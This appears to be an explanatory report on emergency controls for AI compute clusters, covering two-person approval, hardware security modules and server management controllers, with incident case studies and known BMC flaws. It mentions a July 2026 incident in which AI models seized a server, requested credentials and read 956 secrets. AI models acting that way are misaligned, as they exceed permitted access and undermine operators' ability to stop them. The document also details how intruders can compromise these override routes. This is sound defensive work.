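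In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared people working alone with crews of two in simulated flight. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automated system had failed to flag, and to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. A second person seems to add little protection when both trust the same machine, as Bybit's approvers did.

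Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a dose before a patient receives it. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving more than 5,000 doses at a children's hospital. Where the hospital required a second check, there was no clear link between checking and fewer errors. Very few of the checks were independent, because the second nurse usually already knew the first nurse's answer. Errors were less common where nurses double-checked without being told to, although those nurses may have been more careful anyway.

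In 1993, Karau and Williams reviewed 78 studies of reduced effort in groups and found that people's effort dropped less when they expected someone to evaluate their individual contribution. An approval system should therefore record each approver's decision by name, and someone should later review a sample of these decisions. Operators could also occasionally send false requests that a careful approver ought to reject, as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray displays to keep screeners alert.

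Approvers also need to feel able to refuse. Barrett and colleagues see little value in a system where nobody can say no, and they note that an engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a suspicious request from a manager or from someone standing at their desk. They suggest letting the approver refer the request to a security team afterwards, and having someone independently audit some or all such approvals.

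### Which actions should need two people?

Whether an action should require a second person depends on the harm it would do if taken by mistake. Stopping a training job wrongly loses the work done since the last checkpoint, while failing to stop it in time may let an intruder finish copying a model. One person should therefore usually be able to stop a job. The 5.9% chance of misuse in the three-holder example is more tolerable for this action because an intruder would mostly gain the ability to interrupt work. An operator might reasonably require two people to stop an entire service that customers rely on, unless there is evidence of a takeover.

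Restarting, by contrast, should require a second person's agreement. OpenAI's staff resumed their hacking tests on 7 July 2026 before anyone had dealt with the models' behaviour, and waiting for someone outside the team to agree would have done little harm. Creating an administrator, deleting backups, replacing a signing key and reinstalling many servers should also require a second person, because one bad decision can be hard or impossible to reverse. For the most valuable keys, an operator can enforce the quorum in hardware, for example by issuing cards that unlock a hardware security module only when enough of their holders are present.

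Break-glass accounts are the hardest case, since staff may need one because the approval system is down. Microsoft advises operators to decide in advance who can approve changes during an incident, and to document an emergency route with a review afterwards. One possible compromise is a time limit. The system asks for a second approver and alerts every key holder, and if nobody responds within, say, 15 minutes, the first person may go ahead alone. An intruder with one stolen key would have to wait those 15 minutes, and any key holder who saw the alert could refuse the request. The delay would be tolerable in most lockouts, but the timer has to run on equipment that the lockout has not affected, or the operator will again have to rely on a key in a safe and one person trusted to use it alone.

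## What can hardware security modules protect?

A hardware security module (HSM) makes a signing key very hard to copy. It is a small sealed computer, available as a server card, a rack-mounted box or a rented cloud service. The HSM generates the key from its own source of random numbers and keeps it inside. When an authorised computer sends a message, the HSM returns a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key. Many models erase their keys if sensors detect someone opening or drilling into the case.

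Smart cards and security keys are pocket-sized devices that apply the same idea. A six-digit PIN has only a million possible values, so a thief who has copied a file protected by one can try them all. If a device locks after ten wrong guesses, the thief's chance of guessing the PIN falls to 1 in 100,000. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, says such hardware can enforce rules including retry limits, growing delays and self-destruction, but warns that attackers may still extract the key or break into the device.

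An HSM that erases its keys when it detects tampering protects them from thieves, but a faulty sensor or a clumsy move to another rack can also make it erase a key that the operator needs. The operator therefore needs the same key in at least two HSMs at different sites, and must guard each one. Renting an HSM avoids that work, but staff usually reach a rented HSM through a cloud account, which may depend on the identity provider that has failed. An HSM in a building that staff can enter is safer for emergencies.

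### Using an HSM in an emergency

Before an emergency, the operator has to create a signing key in the HSM for a new certificate authority and install the matching public key on the cluster's API servers, which can trust more than one authority. The new authority is reserved for emergencies so that its key can stay locked the rest of the time. The cluster's main authority is a poor choice because the control plane may need it for everyday work.

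Suppose the identity provider fails while engineers need to stop a faulty training job. The card holders travel to the HSM, and a quorum of them insert their cards and enter their PINs. On a laptop kept for this purpose, a responder prepares a certificate request that specifies the responder's name, administrator rights and a two-hour lifetime. The card holders check these details on a separate screen, the HSM signs the certificate, and they lock the device again. The responder sends the certificate to the API server and, once it passes the signature check and the server's other usual checks, stops the job.

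This method avoids the main weakness of kubeadm's administrator certificate, which is that it lasts a year and Kubernetes cannot revoke it individually. There is no administrator certificate to copy between emergencies. Someone who steals one during an emergency has two hours to use it, although that may be long enough to create other credentials.

The HSM could instead sign a stop command. The operator would have to write a small program for each server or power controller to check the signature and then shut down the work. Each command should name the cluster and include a serial number and an expiry time, so that an intruder who records it can't reuse it. A stolen stop command is less dangerous than a stolen administrator certificate because it can only interrupt work. But an intruder who controls a server may be able to disable its shutdown program, so the operator still needs a way to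 cut the power.

### What must still work?

A hardware security module (HSM) can keep a key safe and still be useless in an emergency, because many other things have to work at the same time.

| What must work | How it might fail | Possible preparation |
|---|---|---|
| The HSM and its power supply | A fault erases the key | A second HSM at another site |
| The cards, the PINs and enough holders | A holder is away or forgets a PIN | Spare holders and regular tests |
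| The laptop that sends the request | Software is missing, or an intruder has altered it | An offline laptop that staff use in every drill |
| The clocks | The API server rejects a valid certificate | A manual time check before signing |
| The public key on the API servers | Staff left it out when they rebuilt the cluster | A test after every rebuild |
| The API server and a route to it | An overload or a network fault | An out-of-band network, and a way to cut the power |

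If each of these six works 99% of the time and they fail independently, the whole procedure fails in about 6% of attempts (1 − 0.99⁶).

Joyner and colleagues warn that a wrong clock can make a system accept expired certificates and reject valid ones. They accept expiry times for deliberately brief access, provided that staff also have a way to repair the system that does not depend on its clock. For a cluster, that could mean signing in at the server's own console to correct the clock.

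### DigiNotar: misusing a key without stealing it

An intruder who controls a computer that is allowed to request signatures from an HSM can sign without a copy of the key. In 2011, an intruder gained this kind of access at DigiNotar, a Dutch company whose certificates browsers worldwide accepted as proof of a website's identity. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes how the intruder misused keys that DigiNotar kept in an HSM in a highly secured room.

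The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June, reached the network of certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Physical security did not prevent this because the intruder had gained full administrator rights and compromised all eight servers that managed certificate authorities, and the HSM signed the requests that came from them.

As a safeguard, DigiNotar staff had to activate each key with a smart card before the HSM would use it. But some servers were automatically signing lists of revoked certificates, which required their keys to be active. DigiNotar had no records of when staff had activated keys. The card for one authority, which served retail payments, had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout. If so, the intruder could not have issued certificates with that authority's key.

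DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about. By the end of the month, it believed it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed a false certificate for Google's websites, which someone posted publicly on 28 August. Attackers had been using that certificate for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

The investigators identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the compromised servers, where the intruder had tampered with them. Certificate rules therefore required DigiNotar to revoke every certificate the affected authorities had issued, and required software makers to stop trusting those authorities. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September 2011.

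An AI company can keep an emergency key locked almost all year, as DigiNotar reportedly did with its payments key. It can't do that with the key that signs everyday logins, so it has to restrict which requests a computer can send to the hardware security module (HSM) and how often. It also needs to send the HSM's log to a machine that the requesting computer's administrators cannot change.

### The stolen Microsoft key

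The intruders who read US officials' email in 2023 had a copy of a Microsoft signing key, so they did not need to control Microsoft's signing servers. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up to study major incidents, calls the intrusion preventable in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group responsible, which the Board links to China, got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

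Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software let the key open business and government mailboxes too. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. But it was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether that year after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage. It also had no automatic alert for active keys that were too old. The panel concluded that the stolen key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys or had set up such an alert.

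Microsoft investigated 46 theories about the theft. In September 2023, it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It later found no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, but took until March 2024 to correct its public account. When the panel finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the intruders had obtained the key, and lacked the logs to find out.

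If Microsoft had kept the key in an HSM that never released it, the key could not have leaked in a server's crash dump. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends keeping such keys in isolated storage, using HSMs where feasible, and replacing the keys automatically, perhaps every month. It acknowledges that traditional HSMs may not work at every scale, since a large cloud provider has to sign an enormous number of tokens. Emergency access might need only a dozen signatures a year, so scale is no obstacle to using an HSM for it.

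Microsoft reported in September 2024 that it now creates, stores and automatically replaces these keys in its own HSM service. In April 2025 it said it had also moved the program that signs consumer tokens to confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts. The move addresses the weakness at DigiNotar by making the computer that requests signatures harder to take over.

Replacing a key is safer if systems accept both the old and new keys for a time. For software updates, Joyner and colleagues describe a method in which systems accept signatures from either key until staff know that the new one works, and only then stop trusting the old one. They recommend replacing keys regularly so that the process is likely to work after a key is stolen. Microsoft's experience supports that advice, since its staff had come to see replacing a key as a cause of outages.

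### How much difference would an HSM have made?

A stolen copy of a signing key works from anywhere until every system stops trusting the key. An intruder who can only request signatures loses that ability as soon as staff cut off the requesting computer. Anything already signed remains valid until it expires or staff revoke it, which is why DigiNotar's users were still in danger in August.

In the July 2026 incident, a hardware security module (HSM) could have kept later agents from regaining access with leftover key material. It would not have stopped the first models from requesting credentials while they controlled the server, and it would have offered little protection if those credentials had been valid for a year. An HSM therefore works best with short-lived credentials.

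A separate record of what the HSM has signed would also help. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud providers record every token they issue and reject any token not in that record. This check would expose a token signed with a stolen key. It would be less useful against an intruder like the one at DigiNotar, who deleted or altered database records on the certificate servers. Emergency certificates are few, so the card holders could write down each serial number.

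### What FIPS 140-3 certification covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for devices and software that handle cryptographic keys. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), accredited laboratories test whether a product meets the requirements, and American and Canadian officials review the results. US federal agencies must treat data encrypted without this validation as unprotected. Private companies can choose whether to require it.

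The standard has four security levels and 11 areas of requirements. NIST lists areas such as the product's interfaces, user roles, physical security, self-tests and management of secret values. The levels differ in physical security, which matters if an intruder could be alone with the device. A level 2 device has to show evidence of tampering, while a level 3 device has to erase its secrets when someone opens its cover. Level 4 adds protection against attacks from any direction and against abnormal temperatures or voltages.

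The certificate applies to the product, so it is no evidence of how a particular operator uses that product. The laboratory does not check which computers may request signatures, whether staff leave their cards in the reader, or who knows the combination of the safe. DigiNotar's intruder exploited the way the company used its HSM, so a higher certification level would not have helped.

Certification can also lag behind the product. An Intel module spent at least 341 days on the list of products under review, 250 of them waiting for the review to start, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. This is only one example, and the programme has a separate route for fixing known vulnerabilities. But an operator whose rules allow only certified versions might have to choose between an old version with a known flaw and a corrected one still under review.

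Certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, were due to move to a historical list in September 2026. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* says existing systems may continue to use products with those certificates. An HSM on the historical list may therefore still be safe, but an operator should ask whether its maker still provides security updates.

### Google's smart cards in 2012

On 27 September 2012, Google's transport team emailed thousands of employees to say that the Wi-Fi password on the company's buses had changed. So many of them looked it up that they overwhelmed an internal password manager that Google had built for a small group of administrators. The backup copy failed in the same way. *The Intersection of Security and Reliability*, the first chapter of O'Reilly's *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, describes the repair.

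The on-call engineer in New York did not know that restarting the password manager required an HSM smart card. The service had never failed in its five years, so the engineer had no experience repairing it. Google kept the cards in safes at several other offices. A colleague in Australia could not open the safe there because its combination was stored in the password manager. Another colleague in California had memorised the combination of the local safe and took out a card, but the service still would not start.

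The Australian engineers then spent an hour drilling open their safe, but got the same error message with their cards. The team took another hour to realise that the green light on the card reader did not mean the card was in correctly. When they turned the card over, the service restarted.

The stored combination, the best-known part of the story, blocked only one office. When the drilling began, the team already had a working card from California, taken from a second safe whose combination someone knew by heart. The longer-lasting problem was that nobody knew how to insert the card, which only practice or a picture on the reader would have solved. Operators should require each card holder to restart a test service with the actual card, since checking that the card is in the safe would not have revealed this mistake.

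### The jammed safe of February 2020

The internet's name system has a root key, which lets computers check that the answers they receive about web addresses are genuine. About four times a year, officials and trusted volunteers hold a ceremony where they take the HSMs that hold the root key out of safes and use them to sign the keys for the coming months. Participants check one another's steps, and anyone can watch live online.

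On 11 February 2020, the day before a root key signing ceremony in El Segundo, California, staff found that one of the safes would not open. IANA, which manages the DNS root, wrote in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that the safes held equipment including the HSMs. Schneier reports in *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020) that a locking mechanism would not retract, and that staff could not hold the ceremony on the backup date of 13 February either.

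A locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the safe's lock, according to The Register (2020). On 15 February, Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that staff had opened the safe, were installing a new lock and planned to start the ceremony at midnight UTC, about three days late.

The delay did not affect internet users, because an earlier ceremony had already produced the signatures they needed at the time. IANA also had a complete replica of the facility in Virginia. Google had no prepared signatures and no other way to restart its password manager, so every hour spent on its safe prolonged the outage.

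The pandemic soon tested the ceremony again. Murphy (2020), in *Coronavirus could cause "high risk of widespread outages", ICANN says*, reported that ICANN, the body that oversees the name system, feared failures in July if too few people could attend the next ceremony. ICANN held it in April with as few staff as possible. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* says that four of the trusted volunteers sent their safe-deposit keys to staff, who stood in for them. The Register reported that the ceremony covered nine months of signing instead of the usual three.

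This kept the system running but made it less secure. Staff temporarily held keys that outsiders normally hold, and anyone who stole the prepared signatures could have misused them for longer. An AI company could likewise prepare a few administrator certificates in case its HSM becomes unreachable. It would then have to guard those certificates as closely as any other break-glass credential, and would lose much of the benefit of the HSM.

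### Published flaws

In December 2025, researchers reported flaws in several of Entrust's nShield HSM appliances. An attacker with physical access could open the case of some models without leaving evidence and gain extra privileges on the electronics around the HSM itself. The remedy is to update the firmware and strictly control physical access to the rack.

Two months earlier, academic researchers had shown that an attacker with physical access to a server could extract secrets from confidential virtual machines on recent Intel and AMD processors. The attack, called TEE.fail, needed less than $1,000 of equipment. Companies such as Microsoft use these processors, which are not HSMs, to protect signing programs. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what the technology is meant to prevent, so operators have to rely on locked rooms and trusted staff.

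In September 2024, the French security company NinjaLab showed that it could clone some YubiKeys, the security keys that many companies give their administrators. The attacker needed brief physical access to the key and about €11,000 of equipment. Yubico had already changed the software in new keys, but owners cannot update old ones and have to replace them. The flaw was in code from the chip maker Infineon and had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria certification evaluations.

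A thief could clone the key to a break-glass account and put the original back in the safe. Sealing each key in a numbered, tamper-evident bag would make that harder to hide.

In 2019, Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, reported a more serious flaw. Two of its researchers found that anyone able to send commands to one manufacturer's HSM could take it over without a password and extract all its secrets. An attacker would mainly have needed expert labour. The manufacturer issued a firmware update, which operators had to install.

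In 2017, researchers found that another piece of Infineon code produced weak keys. An attacker could work out the private key from the public one without touching the device. For a common key size, the computing would cost an estimated $20,000 to $40,000. Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards until their holders updated them. Other devices needed new keys, generated with corrected software or on different hardware.

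Both Infineon flaws affected products from several companies. An operator that buys its main and backup devices from different brands may still get the same chip or code in both, so a single flaw could cause both to fail. The operator should ask the makers of these devices which chips and code they use.

Spare HSMs guard against breakdowns, but each one that can recover a key also gives an attacker another device to target. *SafetyPin* (Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and Mazières, 2020) examined phone backup services, in which a phone typically encrypts its backup key so that any one of five HSMs can recover it. A flaw in any one of the five could expose millions of users. The paper proposes spreading the trust over a large group of cheap devices, and tests the idea on 100 of them. That many would be excessive for a few emergency keys, but an operator could split a key between two HSMs of different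 designs, so that an attacker has to break both, and keep a spare of each in case one fails.

### What AI companies say about their hardware

AI companies publish little about where they keep the keys that control their clusters. Google, which gives the most detail, keeps the login keys it would need in its worst lockouts offline on tamper-resistant hardware. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it replaces signing keys automatically where possible and protects its identity systems with hardware-backed sign-in.

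OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that it stored the secrets for its research infrastructure in key management services and limited which people and programs could retrieve them. Such services often use HSMs to protect the master key that encrypts everything else. But the HSM no longer protects a secret once the service has decrypted it for an authorised program. That may be why the models could read 956 secrets in July 2026, although OpenAI has not said whether an HSM protected that store.

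Anthropic announced stricter security in May 2025, emphasising two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on the data leaving its systems. Those measures also depend partly on keys. If the approval system's signing key is an ordinary file, an intruder who copies it may be able to forge approvals. Companies could safely disclose whether they keep such keys in HSMs and how often they replace them, since neither fact would help an attacker much.

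## Can the management controllers inside servers serve as an override?

The baseboard management controller (BMC) on a server's main board has its own processor, memory, operating system and accounts, so staff can use it when nothing else on the server works. The security researcher Moore (2026) notes in *Lights Out* that a BMC starts as soon as the server has mains power and keeps running, even while the server is shut down, until someone cuts the mains power.

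A single login to a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) lets staff switch the server on or off, see its screen, type on its keyboard, start it from a different disk image and replace its firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system. Staff usually send these commands through IPMI, a protocol from 1998, or Redfish, its newer replacement.

A baseboard management controller (BMC) may have its own network port or share one with the server. With its own port, it can be on a separate network that ordinary users cannot reach. With a shared port, the switch applies the server's access rules to the BMC too, and one unplugged cable cuts off both. Kerner (2026) reports in *Out of band, out of mind* that a BMC on a shared port can automatically join the ordinary network after its configuration resets.

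### BMCs in current AI servers

An AI rack contains many BMCs. In NVIDIA's GB200 racks, each of the 18 compute trays has one. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* also lists nine switch trays, which connect the GPUs and have one BMC each. Every compute tray also holds two BlueField network cards, which are small computers with their own BMCs. That makes 63 BMCs in a rack and 8,064 in the 128-rack design. Lenovo also lists a controller in each power shelf of its GB300 racks.

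NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems* describes a management network that links the BMCs of the compute and switch trays. The cluster's management nodes connect directly to this network, and NVIDIA's cluster software controls each server's power through its BMC. One person can therefore operate thousands of machines from a single screen, but an intruder who takes over a management node may be able to do the same.

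Different brands of server often use the same BMC chips and firmware. HPE, for example, sells a GB200 tray that uses an ASPEED management chip and NVIDIA's version of OpenBMC, an open-source firmware project. A flaw in OpenBMC can therefore affect servers from several manufacturers.

### A rescue through the BMC

If a faulty update keeps a server from starting while the identity provider is down, an engineer cannot sign in to the cluster, and the server would not respond anyway.

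The engineer connects to the out-of-band network from a computer in the building, or through a gateway that accepts a local credential. The engineer takes the BMC's password from an offline store, signs in and checks the serial number to confirm it is the right server. The engineer then reads the hardware log and the server's screen to see whether a part has failed or the software cannot load.

If the cause is one wrong setting, the engineer can correct it through the remote keyboard. Otherwise the engineer chooses a clean system image, which the BMC presents to the server as if it were a USB drive, and restarts the server from it. The server reinstalls itself while the engineer watches the screen. Once the identity provider is back, staff record who used the BMC password and replace it.

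The rescue depends on the management network, which was down when Facebook's engineers needed it in October 2021. It also requires an account that the BMC can check by itself. Some operators connect their BMCs to the company directory so that staff can use their ordinary logins, but those logins fail when the directory does. The BMC's firmware has to be working too. Staff can often restart a frozen BMC remotely through the server's operating system, but in this case the operating system is down, so someone would have to disconnect the tray from its power.

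Staff can easily overlook where the clean image is stored. If it is on a file server that depends on the identity provider, they can get into the BMC but can't get the image they need to install.

### Controlling thousands of servers

An engineer switching off servers by hand might need 10 minutes for each one. At that rate, the 2,304 compute trays in NVIDIA's largest published layout would take one engineer 384 hours, or a team of ten more than 38 hours. A script that switches off 100 trays at a time, at 10 seconds per batch, would finish in about 4 minutes. The BMCs are therefore a practical way to stop a whole cluster only if staff have written and tested the script beforehand.

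Some BMCs will probably not respond. If 1% fail, 23 trays with 92 GPUs keep running. Losing the other trays would end a large training job, but 92 GPUs are enough to run many models, and Kubernetes may move work to them. The script should list every tray that did not confirm the command, so someone in the building can go straight to it.

Reinstalling thousands of servers is much slower than switching them off, because each has to download an image and pass its checks. Google's installation system, for example, could not keep up after a bug wiped its machines' disks.

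The passwords are another difficulty. If every BMC shared one password, a single theft would expose the whole cluster, but thousands of different passwords are too many to type from a sheet of paper in a safe. An operator could keep the different passwords in an encrypted file on an offline laptop and require a quorum to unlock it.

The software that sends commands to all the BMCs also needs protection. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) reports a flaw in Ironic, an open-source program for installing and managing physical servers, that let some users send BMC commands they weren't authorized to send. The patch blocks those commands in certain maintenance tasks, and OpenStack warned that the change could break existing procedures. An operator whose emergency script relies on such commands should retest it after an update like this.

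### Why is a BMC attractive to an intruder?

An intruder with a BMC login has the same powers as an engineer using the BMC in an emergency. Security software usually runs inside the server's operating system and cannot monitor what the BMC is doing. The US NSA (2023) warned that intruders could use a BMC to switch off the server's start-up protections, change stored data and spread harmful instructions across a network.

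Removing an intruder from a BMC is also hard. The BMC stores its firmware, settings and accounts on a separate memory chip, so reinstalling the operating system or replacing the server's disks does not affect them. In 2019, the security company Eclypsium showed that altered BMC firmware on a rented cloud server could remain there when the server passed to the next customer.

Some BMCs can also read the server's memory. In 2019, researchers used this ability to recover encryption keys from an HPE server that the NotPetya malware had locked. An intruder might use the same ability to read a model's weights or users' data, and the operating system would have no record of it.

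Moore found that on many servers, an administrator of the operating system can manage the BMC without a BMC password. This works through connections inside the case, so putting the BMC on a separate network does not prevent it. An intruder who gains administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster can often become administrator of its servers, and might then add an account to each server's BMC, compromising the emergency route before staff try to use it.

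This matters most where one company rents whole servers to another, because the customer is normally the administrator. For *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) tested 32 clusters from 25 GPU cloud companies between April and July 2026. Some providers had left their BMC networks open to customers, which exposed information about other customers. On at least one server, a customer could also reach the management side of a BlueField card, where changes survive when the provider reinstalls the server. The researchers say that they either received confirmation of a fix from each provider or checked it themselves.

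### Attacks through BMCs

Publicly reported attacks are few but serious. In 2018, criminals used default passwords on management interfaces to get into Linux servers and install the JungleSec ransomware. In 2021, researchers reported iLOBleed, malicious firmware that had been in the BMCs of HPE servers since about 2020 and could wipe the servers' disks on command. When administrators tried to update the firmware, iLOBleed simulated the installation and stayed in place.

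More recently, researchers from the security company Lava found a ransom demand on an HPE server's BMC login page. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026), nobody has confirmed whether the intruder encrypted any data. The intruder at least had enough access to change the page.

Eclypsium has suggested that such attacks are rare because an intruder first has to reach the management network, and organisations with many BMCs usually keep that network separate. Attacks may also go unnoticed, so the small number of known cases is only modestly reassuring. Few companies inspect their BMC firmware, and an intruder in the firmware can avoid the tools that would normally raise an alert.

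### CVE-2024-54085

In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-54085) in MegaRAC, BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. An intruder who could reach an affected BMC could gain full control of it without a password. AMI rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity.

Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says the possible effects of an attack on these controllers include hidden malware, altered firmware, physical damage to the hardware, and endless restarts that the operator could not stop remotely. An intruder who spread through a management network could use the operator's own override to do this to thousands of servers.

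On 25 June 2025, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue. CISA did not name the attackers or victims in its notice, or say how many servers were affected, so the public record does not show how much harm the flaw caused. Federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the remedy or stop using the product.

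AMI had released corrected firmware in March, but operators could not install it until each server maker had adapted and tested it for its own products. HPE updated its Cray XD670 servers for AI work that same month, according to GIXtools' *AMI MegaRAC authentication bypass flaw is being exploitated, CISA warns*. Other makers took longer. A server could therefore remain vulnerable even if its operator installed every update on the day its maker released it.

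Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reports that AMI had fixed a similar flaw in 2023, before this one appeared with much the same effect.

### How many BMCs are exposed to the internet?

BMCs should never be reachable from the public internet, but on 6 May 2026 Lava counted 36,872 there that responded to IPMI. Of these, 24,650 gave out data derived from a password before login. A stranger could use that data to test password guesses without the BMC detecting it. Researchers first published this weakness in 2013. It is part of the IPMI standard, so makers cannot remove it with an ordinary patch.

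Moore's scan, presented in August, found 83,659 exposed BMCs. This total is larger mainly because it includes those that respond only to other protocols. TechSpot reported that as many as 75,000 had the 2013 weakness, but Moore's slides give 24,129, close to Lava's figure. A 2013 census had found about 100,000 exposed BMCs, so there has been some improvement, although the methods differ.

These are counts of internet addresses at one moment, and BTW Media cautions against reading them as counts of servers, companies or break-ins. Moore also classified about a fifth of all responding devices as decoys set up by researchers to attract attackers, and excluded them from the BMC total. Most large AI clusters are probably not among the exposed addresses, but some GPU servers are. Lava found two at an American provider that still had factory passwords it could work out, and the provider closed the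 exposure after Lava reported it. Kerner writes that some exposed devices control about a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware and have no password on their web login.

In a takeover, the intruder has already passed the outer defences, so the figures from inside company networks matter more. Nearly 29% of the 126,761 internal BMCs Moore examined had at least one critical flaw. The sample came from customers of runZero, Moore's security company, so it may not represent AI companies. But the result suggests that many operators rely on the network to protect BMCs they have not secured individually.

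### Recent flaws in AI servers

In September 2025, a public notice described a flaw in NVIDIA's GB200, GB300 and B300 systems that could let someone with administrator rights on a server's BMC also gain them on a second controller, which manages the GPU board (GCVE, 2025). An operator that found an intruder in the BMC would therefore have to examine both controllers.

Supermicro, whose boards are common in GPU servers, fixed two flaws that let an intruder install altered firmware on the baseboard management controller (BMC) despite checks meant to prevent it. heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* reports that one existed because an earlier patch was incomplete. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes another flaw, which CoreWeave's security testers found and which could let a BMC administrator permanently compromise the controller. Supermicro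 issued updates for all these flaws and knew of no attacks using them.

Moore's 2026 research went much further, with 123 confirmed flaws across eight suppliers. runZero lists OpenBMC, AMI's MegaRAC and the BMCs of Supermicro, HPE and Dell among the affected products, and is withholding technical details until the agreed disclosure dates. The first details came in September, when *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that could let someone bypass its login or gain extra rights.

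The AI models in Moore's project processed about 38 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in one month. Intruders can use similar tools to examine the same firmware, so operators should expect more BMC flaws and less time to fix each one before somebody exploits it.

### Defences and their limits

In June 2023, the NSA and CISA published guidance on BMCs that recommended stronger credentials, regular updates, firmware checks and a separate network. The same month, federal agencies received an order to take exposed management interfaces off the internet, or otherwise protect them, within 14 days.

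Later US measures have mostly concerned known flaws in general. A 2026 directive, BOD 26-04, tells federal agencies to prioritize flaws that allow complete control. It also requires them to look for signs of an intruder before patching, according to thenote.app's *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog*. Checking first makes particular sense for BMCs, since an update closes the flaw but may leave an intruder's account in place. Private AI companies do not have to follow the directive, but this rule would suit them.

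A separate management network is the most useful defence because an intruder must reach a BMC to attack it. But the management nodes need access to that network, and one compromised BMC may be able to attack its neighbours. Moore therefore recommends letting each BMC communicate only with the machines that manage it. Staff should also block the operating system's access to the BMC where the server allows this, though it would remove some convenient tools, including the remote method of restarting a frozen BMC.

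Unique passwords limit the damage when an intruder takes over one BMC. IPMI requires each BMC to store its passwords in a recoverable form, so the intruder can learn them and try them elsewhere. A unique password may still be too short. Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try every possible factory password of one common type in about an hour. Adding six random letters and digits would lengthen the search to more than six million years.

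Switching off IPMI removes the 2013 weakness, and Redfish can perform most of the same functions over an encrypted connection. But CVE-2024-54085 was a flaw in a Redfish interface, so operators who switch to Redfish still need to use a closed network and install updates promptly.

Someone must be responsible for BMC updates. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) advises companies to decide who owns BMC security, because it can fall between the hardware and security teams. A failed update can also disable a BMC. Staff should install each update on a few servers first, and never on every BMC at once, because a bad update could cut off emergency access to the whole cluster.

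### Can hardware check the BMC's firmware?

A hardware root of trust is a small chip, or part of one, that checks other components before they start. It holds a key or digital fingerprint that software cannot change. When the server receives power, the root of trust checks the signature on the BMC's firmware before the BMC can run it. If the signature is wrong, the root of trust can stop the BMC from starting or restore a good copy of the firmware. Some designs also send a signed report of their findings for another computer to check.

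NIST's SP 800-193, published in 2018, recommends that such a system protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that occur and recover from them. Recovery is especially important for emergency access because a root of trust that only blocks suspicious firmware could leave staff without a working BMC, whether an intruder or a failed update caused the problem.

Google and its partners started OpenTitan, an open chip design, in 2019. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, an open design that chip makers can build into their processors. Outsiders can inspect both designs for mistakes, but a buyer still has to trust that the chip in the server matches the published design.

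The check at start-up would probably expose malicious firmware like iLOBleed, because reporting a false version number would not change the firmware's fingerprint. It would not have stopped someone from exploiting CVE-2024-54085, because the vulnerable firmware was AMI's genuine product and validly signed. It also may not cover settings and accounts, so an administrator account that an intruder added could survive every restart. A BMC can run for months between restarts, and an intruder may be active in its memory during that time. The checks themselves can also fail, as the Supermicro flaws show.

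### Using a BMC during a takeover

Staff who are locked out of a cluster can generally trust a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) as long as it responds. During a takeover, whether they can trust it depends on how much of the system the intruder has compromised.

| What the intruder controls | What staff can use the BMCs for |
|---|---|
| The identity provider or ordinary user accounts | Stopping and reinstalling servers, if the BMCs have separate local credentials |
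| The operating systems of some servers | Stopping those servers, with an outside check that they are off |
| A management node | Stopping servers, after staff disconnect that node and if their BMC credentials still work |
| BMC firmware or the management network | Nothing that staff can rely on |

Staff rarely know at first which of these applies. They can still try to stop servers through the BMCs, because a failed attempt takes only a few minutes and they can check the result independently. Each rack in NVIDIA's design draws up to about 150 kilowatts, so a building meter would clearly show whether a rack was still running. A single compute tray draws about 8 kilowatts at most and would be harder to notice. Staff should not rely on the BMC's own power reading, since an intruder who controls the BMC can make it report any value.

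A BMC keeps running after it switches a server off, so an intruder with access to the BMC can switch the server back on. Staff should therefore disconnect the management network once the servers have stopped, or cut the power by hand if the intruder may already control the BMCs.

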